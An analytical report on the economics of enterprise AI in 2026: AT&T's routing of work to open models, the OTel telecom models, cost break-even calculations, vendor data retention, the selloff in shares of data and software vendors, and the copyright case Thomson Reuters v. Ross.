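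Intercom accepted these risks for defensive reasons. Its engineers could now build in a week products that used to be separate businesses, and it expected software features to protect a company less as more of the value moved to models. If a rival was going to sell a customer-service model, Intercom wanted to sell one first.

Salesforce agreed in June 2026 to buy Fin for $3.6 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Salesforce to buy Irish-founded tech firm Fin for $3.6bn* (2026). That is about nine times the $400 million in annual recurring revenue reported in March, though the price covers the clients and the older software as well as the models. Salesforce sells its own AI agents for customer service. After the sale, a competitor that licensed Apex would depend on a much larger rival, and might well prefer to fine-tune an open model itself.

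## AT&T: moving routine work from paid APIs to open models

AT&T, the American telecoms company, has about 150 uses of AI in production, including transcribing calls, supporting customer service and writing code. Fin and C3 AI sell products built around their models, but for AT&T a model is mostly an operating cost. AT&T's use grew from about 8 billion tokens a day in 2025 to about 45 billion by July 2026. According to Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy*, the company kept its total cost roughly flat, partly by moving work from closed models to open-weight ones.

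If AT&T bought all 45 billion of its daily tokens through APIs at an assumed average price of $3 per million, it would spend $135,000 a day, or about $49 million a year. GSMA Intelligence warns in *AT&T charts a new course with OTel 2.0* that sending every query to a frontier model could be "financially ruinous" at this scale. That seems too strong for a company with annual revenue above $120 billion. But usage grew more than fivefold in about a year, and a bill growing that fast would soon attract attention.

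### How the router chooses a model

Routing means sending each request to the cheapest model judged good enough for it. AT&T built its own router inside LiteLLM, a gateway that connects a company's software to many models. Markus (2026), AT&T's chief data and AI officer, explains in *The Tokenomics Equation* that the router weighs speed, cost and expected quality at each turn of a conversation and can change models partway through. Mark Austin, a vice president in the data office, told Fierce Network that the company scores routing decisions on thousands of benchmark tasks, and that the router can escalate a request from an open model to a premium one.

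Switching models in the middle of a session can raise costs. A provider can store the processed earlier part of a conversation, called a cache, and charge about a tenth of the normal input price to reuse it. A different model has to process the whole conversation again at full price. Suppose a coding session has 200,000 tokens of history, a premium model charges $5 per million input tokens, and an open model charges $1. The next request costs $0.10 in input if the session stays on the premium model and $0.20 if it moves to the open one. Later requests on the open model cost $0.02 each, so moving is cheaper overall by the third request. But if the open model can't finish the task and the premium model's cache has expired, moving back costs $1.00. The router therefore has to estimate how long a session will last as well as how hard it is. Austin said that off-the-shelf routers usually ignore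 the cache.

AT&T also moves whole uses to open models at once. Austin estimates that open models trail frontier models by six to ten months, so he expects an open model can now handle any use AT&T built on a closed model more than a year ago, perhaps with small changes to the prompt. Those uses account for about 25% of AT&T's tokens. The company found seven other uses, mostly classification jobs with a fixed list of answers, that could run on older machine-learning methods instead of generative AI.

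A lab can charge a customer like AT&T a premium for a given task for about a year. According to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*, AT&T plans to keep its employees' spending on the labs flat, so the labs lose most of the growth in their income from AT&T but not necessarily their current income.

The delay might be shorter if AT&T used Chinese models, which include some of the strongest open ones. The company has studied them but relies on American models, mainly Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama.

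### How much has moved, and what it saved

AT&T's executives have given several figures for the share of work on open models. Austin gave one account to Fierce Network and another to The Information, which PYMNTS summarises in *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*. Markus gave a third to the New York Times for Tan's article *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*.

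| Account | What it measures | Open share in 2026 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce Network, August | Tokens | 25% to 40% over the year | 65% to 70%, no date |
| PYMNTS, August | Employees' queries | 40% | 60% to 70% "in the coming years" |
| Tan, about September | AI use | 20% by May, 40% since | Perhaps 60% "in the coming months" |

The current figures agree fairly well. If the share doubled from 20% to 40% between May and late summer, 25% to 40% is a reasonable estimate for the whole year. The share of queries could still differ from the share of tokens, because one long coding session can use as many tokens as thousands of short questions. The dates for the goal are harder to reconcile. AT&T might reach 60% within months and 70% some years later, or the two executives may disagree about the pace.

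The savings figures are all maximums. Markus wrote in July that routing was cutting costs by "as much as 90%", and told the New York Times that AT&T was saving up to 80% compared with earlier in the year. Based on Austin's figures, if tokens rose from 8 billion to 45 billion a day at about the same total cost, the average cost per token fell by about 82%. Open models don't account for the whole drop, because cached input and cheaper closed models would also have lowered the average.

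For coding and some other advanced tasks, the router cut costs by as much as 56% while quality fell by 2%. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, reports a 56% cut in AT&T's whole AI bill, but the passage he quotes from The Information applies the figure only to some tasks. AT&T's developers still use frontier models for complex work such as generating code, and open models for lighter work such as summarising code that colleagues have submitted. The lighter tasks are easier to separate out than the steps of a single coding job because a poor summary does limited harm.

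AT&T hasn't explained how it measured the 2%. If it means two more failures per hundred tasks, those failures could cost more than routing saves, especially when the tasks themselves are cheap. If each task used to cost $1, routing saves $56 per hundred tasks and breaks even when each extra failure costs $28. If each task used to cost 10 cents, the break-even point is $2.80 per failure, which covers less than two minutes of work by a developer who costs $100 an hour.

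### When running your own model pays

A company that runs an open model on its own GPUs replaces a price per token with a fixed monthly cost and a small running cost. It breaks even at a monthly volume of

V = F / (p − c),

where F is the fixed cost per month, such as GPUs and the staff who look after them, p is the API price per token and c is the running cost per token. Suppose F is $500,000, the API costs $3 per million tokens and the company's own model costs $0.50 per million to run. Then

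V = $500,000 / ($3.00 − $0.50) = 200,000 million tokens,

or 200 billion tokens a month, about 6.7 billion a day. All three inputs are assumptions, since AT&T hasn't published its costs.

AT&T's 45 billion tokens a day come to about 1.35 trillion a month. Forty percent of that is 540 billion, well above the break-even volume, and on these assumptions AT&T would save $850,000 a month by running that share itself. A company using 1 billion tokens a day would pay $90,000 a month for the API and $515,000 for its own system.

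The formula leaves out several costs, including idle GPUs. A company has to buy enough capacity for its busiest hour, and most employees don't work at night. If $500,000 pays for GPUs that could process 400 billion tokens a month running nonstop, they have to be busy half the time to break even. AT&T's 540 billion tokens would need two such sets of GPUs, which would lower its monthly saving from $850,000 to $350,000.

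Discounts on cached input narrow the gap between the two prices. Agents reread the same long history at every step, so much of their traffic qualifies. If 80% of all tokens were cached input at a tenth of the price, the average API price would fall from $3 to $0.84. The company's own running cost would also fall, because its servers can reuse stored results.

The company must also test each model on the company's own tasks before relying on it, and repeat any fine-tuning when it moves to a better base model. API sellers also release cheaper models that can do the same work as last year's. The table shows how far each change moves the break-even point, assuming $50,000 a month for evaluation and $100,000 for retraining. Prices are per million tokens.

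| Assumptions | Fixed cost per month | API price | Running cost | Break-even volume per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple case | $500,000 | $3.00 | $0.50 | 200 billion |
| With evaluation and retraining | $650,000 | $3.00 | $0.50 | 260 billion |
| API price halves | $500,000 | $1.50 | $0.50 | 500 billion |
| 80% cached input | $500,000 | $0.84 | $0.14 | 714 billion |
| All three changes | $650,000 | $0.42 | $0.14 | 2.3 trillion |

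With all three changes, the break-even volume is larger than AT&T's entire traffic. None of the changes is extreme, so a company that buys GPUs based on the simple formula could easily be making a mistake.

Companies can also pay another firm by the token to run the open model. Featherless AI's *OTel-2.0-LLM-31B-IT* (2026), for example, lists AT&T's own telecom model at $0.12 per million input tokens and $0.36 per million output tokens. If three quarters of the tokens are input, the average is $0.18, which is below the running cost assumed above. Even if a company could run the model itself for $0.05 per million, it would need about 3.8 trillion tokens a month to recover $500,000 in fixed costs. This is a fairly small model, and hosts charge more for larger ones. But much of the saving evidently comes from choosing an open model, so a company usually needs another reason to own the hardware.

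AT&T rented about 530 GPUs in Microsoft's cloud to prepare training data, and it trained OTel 2.0 on its own premises. In August, de Looper (2026) reported in *AT&T runs OTel 2.0 on AMD and Dell hardware* that the model was in production on AMD chips and Dell servers.

### A model for telecom standards

Austin said AT&T made its own models because most large language models didn't know enough about telecoms to get answers right. The company also wanted practice training models on large groups of GPUs. Working with the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, AT&T released the first OTel (Open Telco) models in March 2026 and OTel 2.0 in July.

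Mobile networks follow technical standards that are hard to learn from ordinary web text. The main set, from the standards body 3GPP, runs to hundreds of thousands of pages. Tavakkoli, Paulk and colleagues (2026) point out in *OTel* that the documents depend on one another and change constantly, so answering one question about network behaviour may require combining the right versions of documents from several groups. Powell adds in *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live* that telecoms has no equivalent of Wikipedia for a model to learn from.

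More than 100 experts from companies and universities helped assemble the first OTel dataset, about 1.1 million examples. Tavakkoli, Diamos and colleagues (2026), in *OTel*, checked its quality by training a separate search model on each portion. The model trained on the best portion ranked the right passage first for 71.1% of questions, compared with 3.9% for the model trained on the worst. After removing bad and duplicate examples, the team kept 326,767, about 30%.

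Fine-tuning on this data helped search models much more than the language models that answer questions. The team trained 17 language models to answer questions from supplied passages, and their scores rose by 3.3 to 9.4 points. The model that was already best gained the least, rising from 84.5% to 87.8%. The smallest search model, with 22 million parameters, rose from 24.1 to 83.8 on a 100-point scale that rewards putting the right passages near the top. That matched the score of an untuned search model more than 360 times its size. A company with a limited budget might therefore do better to train its search model first. Fin also found that most of its improvement came from the systems around the answering model.

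AT&T based OTel 2.0 on Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter open-weight model from Google. The GSMA supplied about 15 billion tokens of documents from seven standards and industry bodies, and other open models turned these into questions, answers and further training text. The process covered more than a trillion tokens, of which AT&T used about 440 billion for training. Microsoft's *First-of-its-kind telecom AI deployment* puts the saving from using open models instead of frontier models for this work at tens of millions of dollars. A saving that large requires a high frontier-model price, since a trillion tokens cost $25 million at $25 per million tokens but only $1 million at $1 per million. Microsoft rented AT&T the GPUs, so it had reason to choose a flattering comparison.

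The training method, orthogonal subspace fine-tuning, aims to prevent forgetting. It breaks each of the model's weight matrices into separate directions, ranks them by how much existing knowledge they seem to carry, and changes only the less important ones. Unlike replay, it doesn't need any of the original training data. AT&T allowed changes to 35% of the directions in each matrix, a fairly low setting chosen to protect the model's general ability to follow instructions. AT&T and the engineering consortium MLCommons haven't yet released their full evaluation, so it is unclear how well this worked.

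### What the benchmark scores cover

The GSMA's leaderboard averages seven telecom tests. They include multiple-choice questions on standards, calculations, reading tables in specifications, and finding the cause of a fault from network logs. Before OTel 2.0, AT&T's team trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters to answer such questions without supplied passages. Tavakkoli and colleagues compared it with general models:

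| Model | Average of seven tests | Faults in network logs | Tables in specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTel, 8.3 billion parameters | 86.0% | 96.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.6% | 82.0% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 78.0% | 37.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 60.0% | 42.0% |

OTel 2.0 then reached 91.7%, according to GSMA Intelligence. Its lead over the four general models in the table is large, but their labs have since replaced all four with newer versions. The general models seem to have answered only about 100 questions on some of the tests, so their scores on individual tests could be off by several points. OTel's training data came partly from the same standards as the test questions, which probably favours it.

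The high score on network logs may owe more to the form of the test than to an understanding of networks. Tavakkoli and colleagues reached about 99% on the test with a simple classifier attached to a language model. Each answer comes from a fixed set, as in the labelling tasks on which small models beat GPT-4 in 2023.

The leaderboard also doesn't measure how well OTel 2.0 would handle AT&T's own network. According to the model's documentation, which FriendliAI reproduces, its training left out event records, performance measurements, radio signal data, traffic inside the 5G core, equipment makers' command manuals and operators' own network designs. General models do badly on this kind of data because operators keep it private. Nobody has tested whether OTel 2.0 can safely carry out the step-by-step procedures that engineers use to change or repair a network.

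This limits what AT&T gains from having its own model. Standards are the same for every operator, and AT&T published the weights under a permissive licence, so its competitors can use OTel 2.0 just as freely. AT&T didn't have much of a lead to protect. Middle East AI News' *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard* (2026) reported that a university's open model with 27 billion parameters led the same leaderboard in June with 89.6%. Only AT&T can train on its own network records, so rivals couldn't copy a version trained on them. Austin said AT&T's work on open models would continue but couldn't promise that future ones would be public.

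### Control of data and of versions

Markus also describes open models as a way to protect the company's intellectual property and control where its data goes. Many companies became more worried about this in 2026, after Anthropic changed how long it kept business customers' data.

Some customers had zero-data-retention contracts, under which the seller deleted prompts and answers after processing them. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept both for 30 days on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, even for those customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives safety as the reason. Someone misusing a model may spread the work over many harmless-looking requests, which a seller can't connect if it stores nothing. Anthropic later gave the example of attackers who steal a business customer's login, whom it can spot only by noticing unusual traffic.

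*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that executives feared the labs would learn from their data or build competing products. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that customers "pay for intelligence twice", once with money and again with their knowledge. Microsoft sells its own AI services, so he had a commercial interest in making this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on business customers' data.

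OpenAI saw an opportunity, and in August its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep the old terms. It also previewed a system that looks for misuse across requests while the content stays on servers the customer controls. OpenAI would receive only a short signal about the type and severity of the activity. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a similar arrangement and, until it was ready, restored zero retention for eligible customers on Fable. By late November, Anthropic's business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

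The strongest form of the complaint lasted less than three months, so retention is a weaker reason to leave the frontier labs than it was in June. Customers still have to send their data to the seller for processing, and the episode showed that a seller can change the terms on a particular model at short notice. Running a model on the company's own servers avoids both problems, but the company then has to secure the system itself, which a security executive described to Forlini as "trading control for responsibility".

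AT&T's move to open models probably had little to do with the retention rule. Its open-model share doubled after May, about when the rule came in, but Markus told the New York Times that he had started looking for alternatives because costs were rising.

Customers can also lose access to a vendor's model suddenly, as happened the same month. Anthropic withdrew its Fable and Mythos models on the evening of 12 June after the US government intervened, and restored Fable on 1 July, according to *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026). A company that had built a service on Fable alone would have had no working model for almost three weeks. Nobody can withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded, and if a host stops offering an open model, the customer can take the same weights to another host.

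A router gives some of this protection even for closed models, because software that already works with several models can switch when one disappears. But AT&T still needs frontier models for its hardest work, and an open model six to ten months behind might not be good enough for that work.

### How typical AT&T is

By late summer 2026, open-weight models were common on two services that connect software to many models. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. On OpenRouter, their share of American use rose from 10% to 58% in a year. AT&T's share, at 40%, is lower than on either service.

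However, Kulp (2026) concluded in August, in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, that open-weight models were far from the norm in business. Scott Likens, PwC's chief AI engineer, said that clients constantly asked about them but that he didn't see them in use "at scale". Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense platform Ramp, called the growth in business spending on them "marginal but meaningful".

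Most of the conflict comes from what each source counts. Ramp measures money, and open models are cheap. If open models handle 56% of tokens at a tenth of the price of closed ones, their share of spending is

0.56 × 0.1 / (0.56 × 0.1 + 0.44 × 1) ≈ 11%.

A company could move most of its tokens to open models and still spend almost nine tenths of its model budget on closed ones. Spending data therefore understate how much work has moved, and token data overstate how much income closed-model labs have lost.

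The advisers count companies, while the gateways count tokens, most of which come from a few heavy users. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 95 might each use 10 million tokens a day, all on closed models, while the other five each use a billion, half of them on open models. Open models would then handle 42% of the tokens, though only 5% of the companies use them. AI agents increase this concentration because each task uses far more tokens than a chat.

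Vercel and OpenRouter also attract developers who want to choose between models, and who are therefore more likely than others to choose an open one. The gateways' figures leave out companies, such as banks, that buy staff subscriptions directly from OpenAI, which makes open models' share look larger. They also leave out companies that run open models on their own servers, which makes that share look smaller.

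AT&T is more like the heavy users than like a typical large company. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that the businesses most interested in open models are those in regulated industries that need to keep data on their own premises, and those whose AI products already work and have enough traffic for the cost to matter. AT&T has that much traffic, and its data team can build a router and train a model.

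Other companies with heavy traffic report similar savings. Pinterest trains open models on its own data and runs them in its own cloud environment. Its chief executive said each transaction costs less than 8% of what it would with comparable closed models. Uber cut the cost of an average AI session by 52%, and its total cost has been flat since March despite much higher use. But Uber made dozens of changes at once, including storing repeated prompts and lowering the effort setting on expensive models, so the saving can't all be attributed to open models.

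Companies with less traffic have less reason to follow. Harman Kaur, technology chief of the security company Tanium, told Kulp that it takes a lot of work early on to decide which model to use, how to host it and where to start. Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, mostly uses models from Anthropic and Amazon. It may later send simple tasks to open models, which its chief executive thinks most software vendors are considering as a hedge against changes in token prices.

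## Software and data vendors: the 2026 share falls and the responses

AT&T cut what it pays for AI models. In early 2026, investors began to fear that AI would also cut what companies pay for ordinary software and for reference data, meaning maintained information such as case law, share prices and company records. A general model with added instructions, but no fine-tuning, triggered this fear. But the fear also applies to fine-tuned models, because a company that can train a model on its own work and run it cheaply has another way to do without a vendor.

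### The falls of February 2026

On Friday 30 January Anthropic released plugins for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, to automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The legal plugin helps in-house lawyers review contracts. It didn't come with a case-law database, and DIGIT reported that Anthropic said licensed attorneys should review the results. On Tuesday 3 February shares of companies that sell information to professionals fell sharply.

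| Company | Main business | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Westlaw legal database, tax software, news | 16% |
| RELX | LexisNexis legal database, scientific publishing | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and tax information | 13% |
| LSEG | Market data, London Stock Exchange | 13% |
| FactSet | Financial data for investors | 10.5% |
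| Sage | Accounting software | 10% |
| Morningstar | Investment research and data | 9% |
| Oracle | Business software and cloud services | 3.4% |
| Microsoft | Business software and cloud services | 2.9% |

The figures for Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer come from Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*, and those for LSEG and Sage from DIGIT. The rest come from Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Reuters reported that Thomson Reuters, its parent company, fell nearly 18% during trading and that LSEG fell no more than 12%. Evans's *AI software sell-off* (2026) reports that RELX and LSEG came under more selling pressure the next day.

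Law Gazette reported that Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer and "related legal technology stocks" lost more than $285 billion over five trading days. That is more than all the legal publishers were worth together, so the figure must include many companies outside law.

The plugins sped up a decline that had already started. Thomson Reuters shares lost about 22% in 2025. They lost about 18% more in January 2026 and about as much again on 3 February, which left them down 33% for the year. RELX shares had almost halved since February 2025.

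Investors gave two main reasons for the falls. Morgan Stanley analysts told clients that most investors they spoke to doubted that Thomson Reuters could keep its legal business growing at the same rate against specialised AI tools. Jonathan McMullan of the fund manager Schroders pointed to per-user pricing, which earns a vendor less if AI lets a customer do the same work with fewer staff, even if that customer is happy with the product.

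### What the accounts show

Revenue was still growing in the autumn. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that its revenue grew 10% to $1.83 billion in July to September 2026. Its legal division, which worried investors most, grew 9% to $788 million. LSEG's *Q3 2026 Trading Update* (2026) reports growth of 8.8% for the whole group and 5.2% for Data & Analytics, the division to which the fears of February most applied. In its *TRADING UPDATE* (2026), RELX described its growth over the first nine months as strong.

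Some of this growth came from AI companies. trend.at's *Thomson Reuters Umsatz steigt um 10 Prozent* (2026) attributes a 12% ($25 million) rise in the Reuters news agency's revenue to licences that let AI developers train on its news. Without the news agency, Thomson Reuters' revenue would still have grown by about 10%.

Thomson Reuters also forecast growth of 8.5% to 9% for the year, up from an earlier forecast of about 8%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company had just sold 51% of its print business and now excludes print from the figure, and its forecast for the legal, corporate and tax divisions has not changed.

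Thomson Reuters' operating profit fell 22%, mainly because the year before had included a one-off gain from a sale. Earnings adjusted for such items rose 14% to $0.81 a share but missed analysts' forecasts, according to Baystreet.ca's *Thomson Reuters’ Financial Results Miss Wall Street Targets*. Growth has also become more expensive. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* reports that the company expected to spend more than $200 million on generative AI in both 2025 and 2026, nearly 3% of its revenue.

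Investors have regained some confidence. Thomson Reuters shares closed a little under $90 in New York on 3 February, and InTickers' *Thomson Reuters Corporation (TRI) Stock Analysis* listed them at $118.11 in early November, about a third higher but still below their price at the start of the year.

Cancellations and discounts show up slowly in Thomson Reuters's accounts, however, because 88% of its revenue is recurring. If its contracts last three years and renewals are spread evenly, about 22% came up for renewal between 3 February and the end of September. If all those customers had won a 10% discount, recurring revenue would be about 2% lower, which is easy to miss in a business growing at 9%. If half of them had left, it would be 11% lower. So the accounts rule out a rush of cancellations, but not a gradual loss of pricing power.

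### Four assets in one subscription

A vendor such as Thomson Reuters sells several things together, and a customer's fine-tuned model affects each of them differently.

The first asset is exclusive data that someone has to keep current, such as live bond prices, analysts' forecasts, or notes on whether a later court has overturned a judgment. A fine-tuned model can't replace this data, because what it learned in training goes out of date. If a company trains a model on a set of records once a quarter and 1% of the records change every week, about 12% of what the model learned will be out of date by the end of the quarter. A report that draws on 20 of those records would then have only about a 7% chance of containing no stale fact, so the model has to look the records up. Fine-tuning can even increase demand for the data, because a model trained to write queries in a vendor's format, as BloombergGPT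 did after three examples, makes the database easier to use.

Public data that a vendor has collected and repackaged is much more exposed. Nobody owns the copyright in US court opinions. The start-up Ross Intelligence had access to about 10 million of them, according to Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, an appeal court's opinion. If each is 5,000 tokens long and a model writes a 500-token summary, the job takes 50 billion input tokens and 5 billion output tokens. At the price that one host charges for AT&T's telecom model, that would cost

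50,000 × $0.12 + 5,000 × $0.36 = $7,800,

where the volumes are in millions of tokens.

Checking the summaries would cost far more. Having lawyers at $100 an hour spend five minutes on each of 1% of the summaries would cost about $833,000. A vendor's main advantage is therefore the checking its editors have already done. But a law firm that handles only patent cases needs only a small part of the collection, which lawyers who already know the subject can check.

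In February, investors were worried about the screens and workflow that vendors charge for by the user. Dow Jones, in the article on Morningstar's site, judged that Anthropic's plugin threatened Thomson Reuters's workflow automation more than its legal database. A customer's own model can replace some of this part of the product, because it can fetch, sort and summarise information without anyone opening the vendor's software. Bridgewater's filter, for instance, does some of the reading that an analyst would otherwise do on a screen.

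If a customer has 1,000 users at $2,400 a year each, and a model lets 600 people do the same work, the vendor's annual income from that customer falls from $2.4 million to $1.44 million even if the customer renews. This can happen without fine-tuning, since the plugins that alarmed investors ran on a general model, but fine-tuning makes the automation cheap enough to run on every document. A vendor can respond by charging for each result, as Fin does, so that its income no longer depends on the number of users.

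The last asset is the customer's own business records, such as ledgers, contracts, emails and support conversations. They are the customer's best training material, and the customer usually owns them, but they are stored in the vendor's software. A vendor can make bulk copying expensive, which would slow any project like AT&T's or Bridgewater's.

Even a company with a full copy needs a system that controls who may see which record. A law firm that acts for two competitors, for example, must keep each client's documents from the team working for the other. If the firm trains one model on everything, the weights can't enforce that rule, and any lawyer who uses the model might get something from a file they are not allowed to open. A retrieval system can check permissions on each request, so the firm has good reason to leave the documents where they are. Vendors now offer permission checks as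 a feature. In August, iManage (2026), whose software stores law firms' documents, announced that it would connect those documents to Thomson Reuters's AI tools while keeping the firms' access rules.

A fine-tuned model therefore does little to reduce the value of this asset, and may increase it. How much a vendor loses depends on how much of its product is exclusive data. Suppose a $2,400 subscription consists of $800 of exclusive data, $600 of repackaged public data and $1,000 of screens and workflow. A customer with a good model of its own would want to buy only the exclusive data, so the vendor has a strong reason not to sell it separately.

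### Selling data to AI tools

Vendors are losing screen time to AI tools and have responded by selling their data through those tools. Typically, an analyst asks an assistant such as Claude how much debt a company has. The assistant sends a request to the vendor's server, which checks that the analyst's employer has paid, returns the figure and records the request. The model receives the data in its prompt and is never trained on it.

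Anthropic's version of Claude for financial firms launched in July 2025 with connections to FactSet and S&P Global, and Anthropic added LSEG in October. Shares in FactSet and LSEG still fell by more than a tenth on 3 February 2026, so investors evidently didn't think a connection to Claude protected the vendors. Other vendors have followed, including Clarivate (2026), which connected its patent and litigation databases to Claude in November 2026.

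It is hard to tell how much these connections earn. LSEG reports strong adoption of its AI products, but its data division's 5.2% growth combines income from AI tools, ordinary subscriptions and price rises. If a bank already pays for the data and now also gets it through Claude, the connection may help secure a renewal without adding any revenue. Morningstar's *London Stock Exchange Group PLC Analysis* from October describes the company as in the early stages of its work on AI.

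A vendor can also charge for each request. In the example above, it lost 400 users, worth $960,000 a year. If the customer's agents make 10 million requests a year, the vendor has to charge 9.6 cents for each to recover that revenue. Agents may well make more requests than the people they replace, since an agent can look up every figure in a report, while an analyst might check only a few. But the customer would want to store and reuse answers. If 70% of requests repeat earlier ones and the contract permits storage, the vendor can bill for only 3 million requests and has to charge 32 cents for each.

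Connections also make it easier for customers to switch vendors. An analyst who has used the same screen for ten years rarely compares it with a rival's, but an AI tool connected to four sources of share prices could send each request to the cheapest, just as AT&T's router chooses between models. The risk to vendors is greatest for data that several of them hold. LSEG seems to be adding data that few others have. It plans to buy Octus, which covers corporate debt, for about $3.5 billion and the bond trading platform Trumid for about $1.75 billion.

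Licences to train on a vendor's archive are a different product and bring in less regular income. An AI developer that has trained on an archive doesn't have to buy it again, although it may pay for new material. The publisher Informa leaves "non-recurring data contracts" out of the growth figure it gives investors, according to dpa-AFX's *Informa 9-month Underlying Revenue Up 6.5%* (2026). Thomson Reuters' revenue from transactions grew 27% in the third quarter, while its recurring revenue grew 9%. If much of the difference came from training licences, that part of the growth may not last.

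### The right to train, and what happens to the weights

An ordinary subscription to reference data often doesn't include the right to fine-tune a model on it. A contract may let staff read, search and quote the data, and even let an AI tool retrieve records to answer questions, without allowing the company to train a model on them.

Companies can also train on licensed data by accident. An investment firm's own research notes contain prices, forecasts and news passages that it received under licence, so a model trained on the notes is trained on that material too. Bridgewater's labels were its own, but many of the documents its investors labelled were other publishers' articles. A fund that copies the method should check the terms for the articles as well as the ownership of the labels. Logs of an AI tool's answers carry the same risk, because they can contain thousands of records from a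 connected database.

The contract also has to specify what happens when it ends. The company can delete the vendor's files and prove that it has done so, but it can't remove the vendor's contribution from the model in the same way, because training spreads the effect of each example across many weights. The parties can agree that the company may keep the model permanently, that it may keep the model but not train it further on the data, or that it must stop using the model after a certain date.

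If the contract requires the company to stop using the model, the vendor has a strong position at renewal. Suppose the model saves the company $200,000 a month, and a replacement would cost $600,000 and take three months to train. Losing the model would cost the company $1.2 million, so the vendor could ask for up to that much on top of what the data is worth. The company has the most bargaining power before it trains anything.

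Companies can limit this risk with LoRA by training one add-on on licensed data and another on their own records, then deleting only the first if the contract ends. This works only if they never train the second add-on on answers from the first. A company that uses continued pretraining or full fine-tuning would instead have to go back to a copy of the weights from before it trained on the licensed data.

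Vendors have reason to be cautious about granting a permanent right to train, because a customer could buy one year's access, train a model on the archive and cancel. The risk is greatest for material that changes slowly, such as explanations of settled law. It is small for live prices, which the customer would still have to buy. Vendors will therefore probably sell training rights more readily for fast-changing data, or charge several years' subscription upfront for those rights.

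### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

Copyright law matters when a company trains on a vendor's material without a licence. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* led to the first US appeal court ruling on whether training an AI system can count as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded the start-up Ross to build a search engine for lawyers. A lawyer typed a question in plain language, and the system returned passages from court opinions without writing any text of its own. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* reports that Ross asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to train on Westlaw and that Thomson Reuters refused.

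Ross then hired a company called LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each had a legal question and four to six passages, which LegalEase labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers took thousands of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries by Thomson Reuters's editors of the points of law in an opinion. The passage labelled "great" was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. A company would use similar examples today to fine-tune a search model. In effect, Ross trained on expert labels that Thomson Reuters had paid for.

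Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the dispute to a jury in 2023, but on 11 February 2025 he reversed himself and ruled for Thomson Reuters on the main points. He now thought that distilling or explaining part of an opinion can be creative enough to earn copyright, and compared the editor's judgment to a sculptor's, ABA Journal reported. On fair use, Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Ross had not produced enough evidence to show either that it wasn't building a substitute for Westlaw or that there was no potential market for training data.

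His ruling covered 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes that Thomson Reuters claimed were infringed. He started with 2,830 headnotes that Ross's own expert had singled out and kept those where the memo's question was so similar to the headnote, and so different from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. He left the rest for trial.

Ross appealed. Thomson Reuters (2025) replied that Ross had created a substitute for Westlaw and harmed the markets for training material and for licences to Westlaw's content. On 29 September 2026 three judges of the Third Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the ruling. Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court ruled against Ross because it had copied for a highly similar purpose and meant to compete directly. Ross had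 run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to Ross.

The judges also found that a market for licensing headnotes as AI training text was developing quickly, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). Thomson Reuters already trained its own products on the headnotes, and the judges did not think the lack of licences to other companies proved there was no market.

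This part of the reasoning can be criticised as circular. Any copyright owner can say that it would have sold a licence, so almost any unlicensed training would count as harming a potential market. The criticism is stronger here because Thomson Reuters had refused to sell Ross a licence. The usual answer is that owners don't have to license their work to a rival, and that refusing one buyer doesn't mean there are no others.

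Direct competition was central to the decision, and the judges stressed that Ross's system generated no text, so Mills goes too far in reading the ruling as denying fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nevertheless expect parties in other AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lower court held in June 2025 that training a language model on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and had to destroy the pirated files.

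A law firm that trained a model on headnotes for its own lawyers would fall between these cases. It wouldn't compete with Westlaw for customers, but it would avoid buying a licence that Thomson Reuters might sell. The firm would almost certainly have a Westlaw contract too, and fair use is no defence if the contract forbids training. The ruling doesn't protect the court opinions, so any company can still train on them. It also leaves open whether Westlaw's system for indexing opinions by topic qualifies for copyright, because Ross failed to argue the point.

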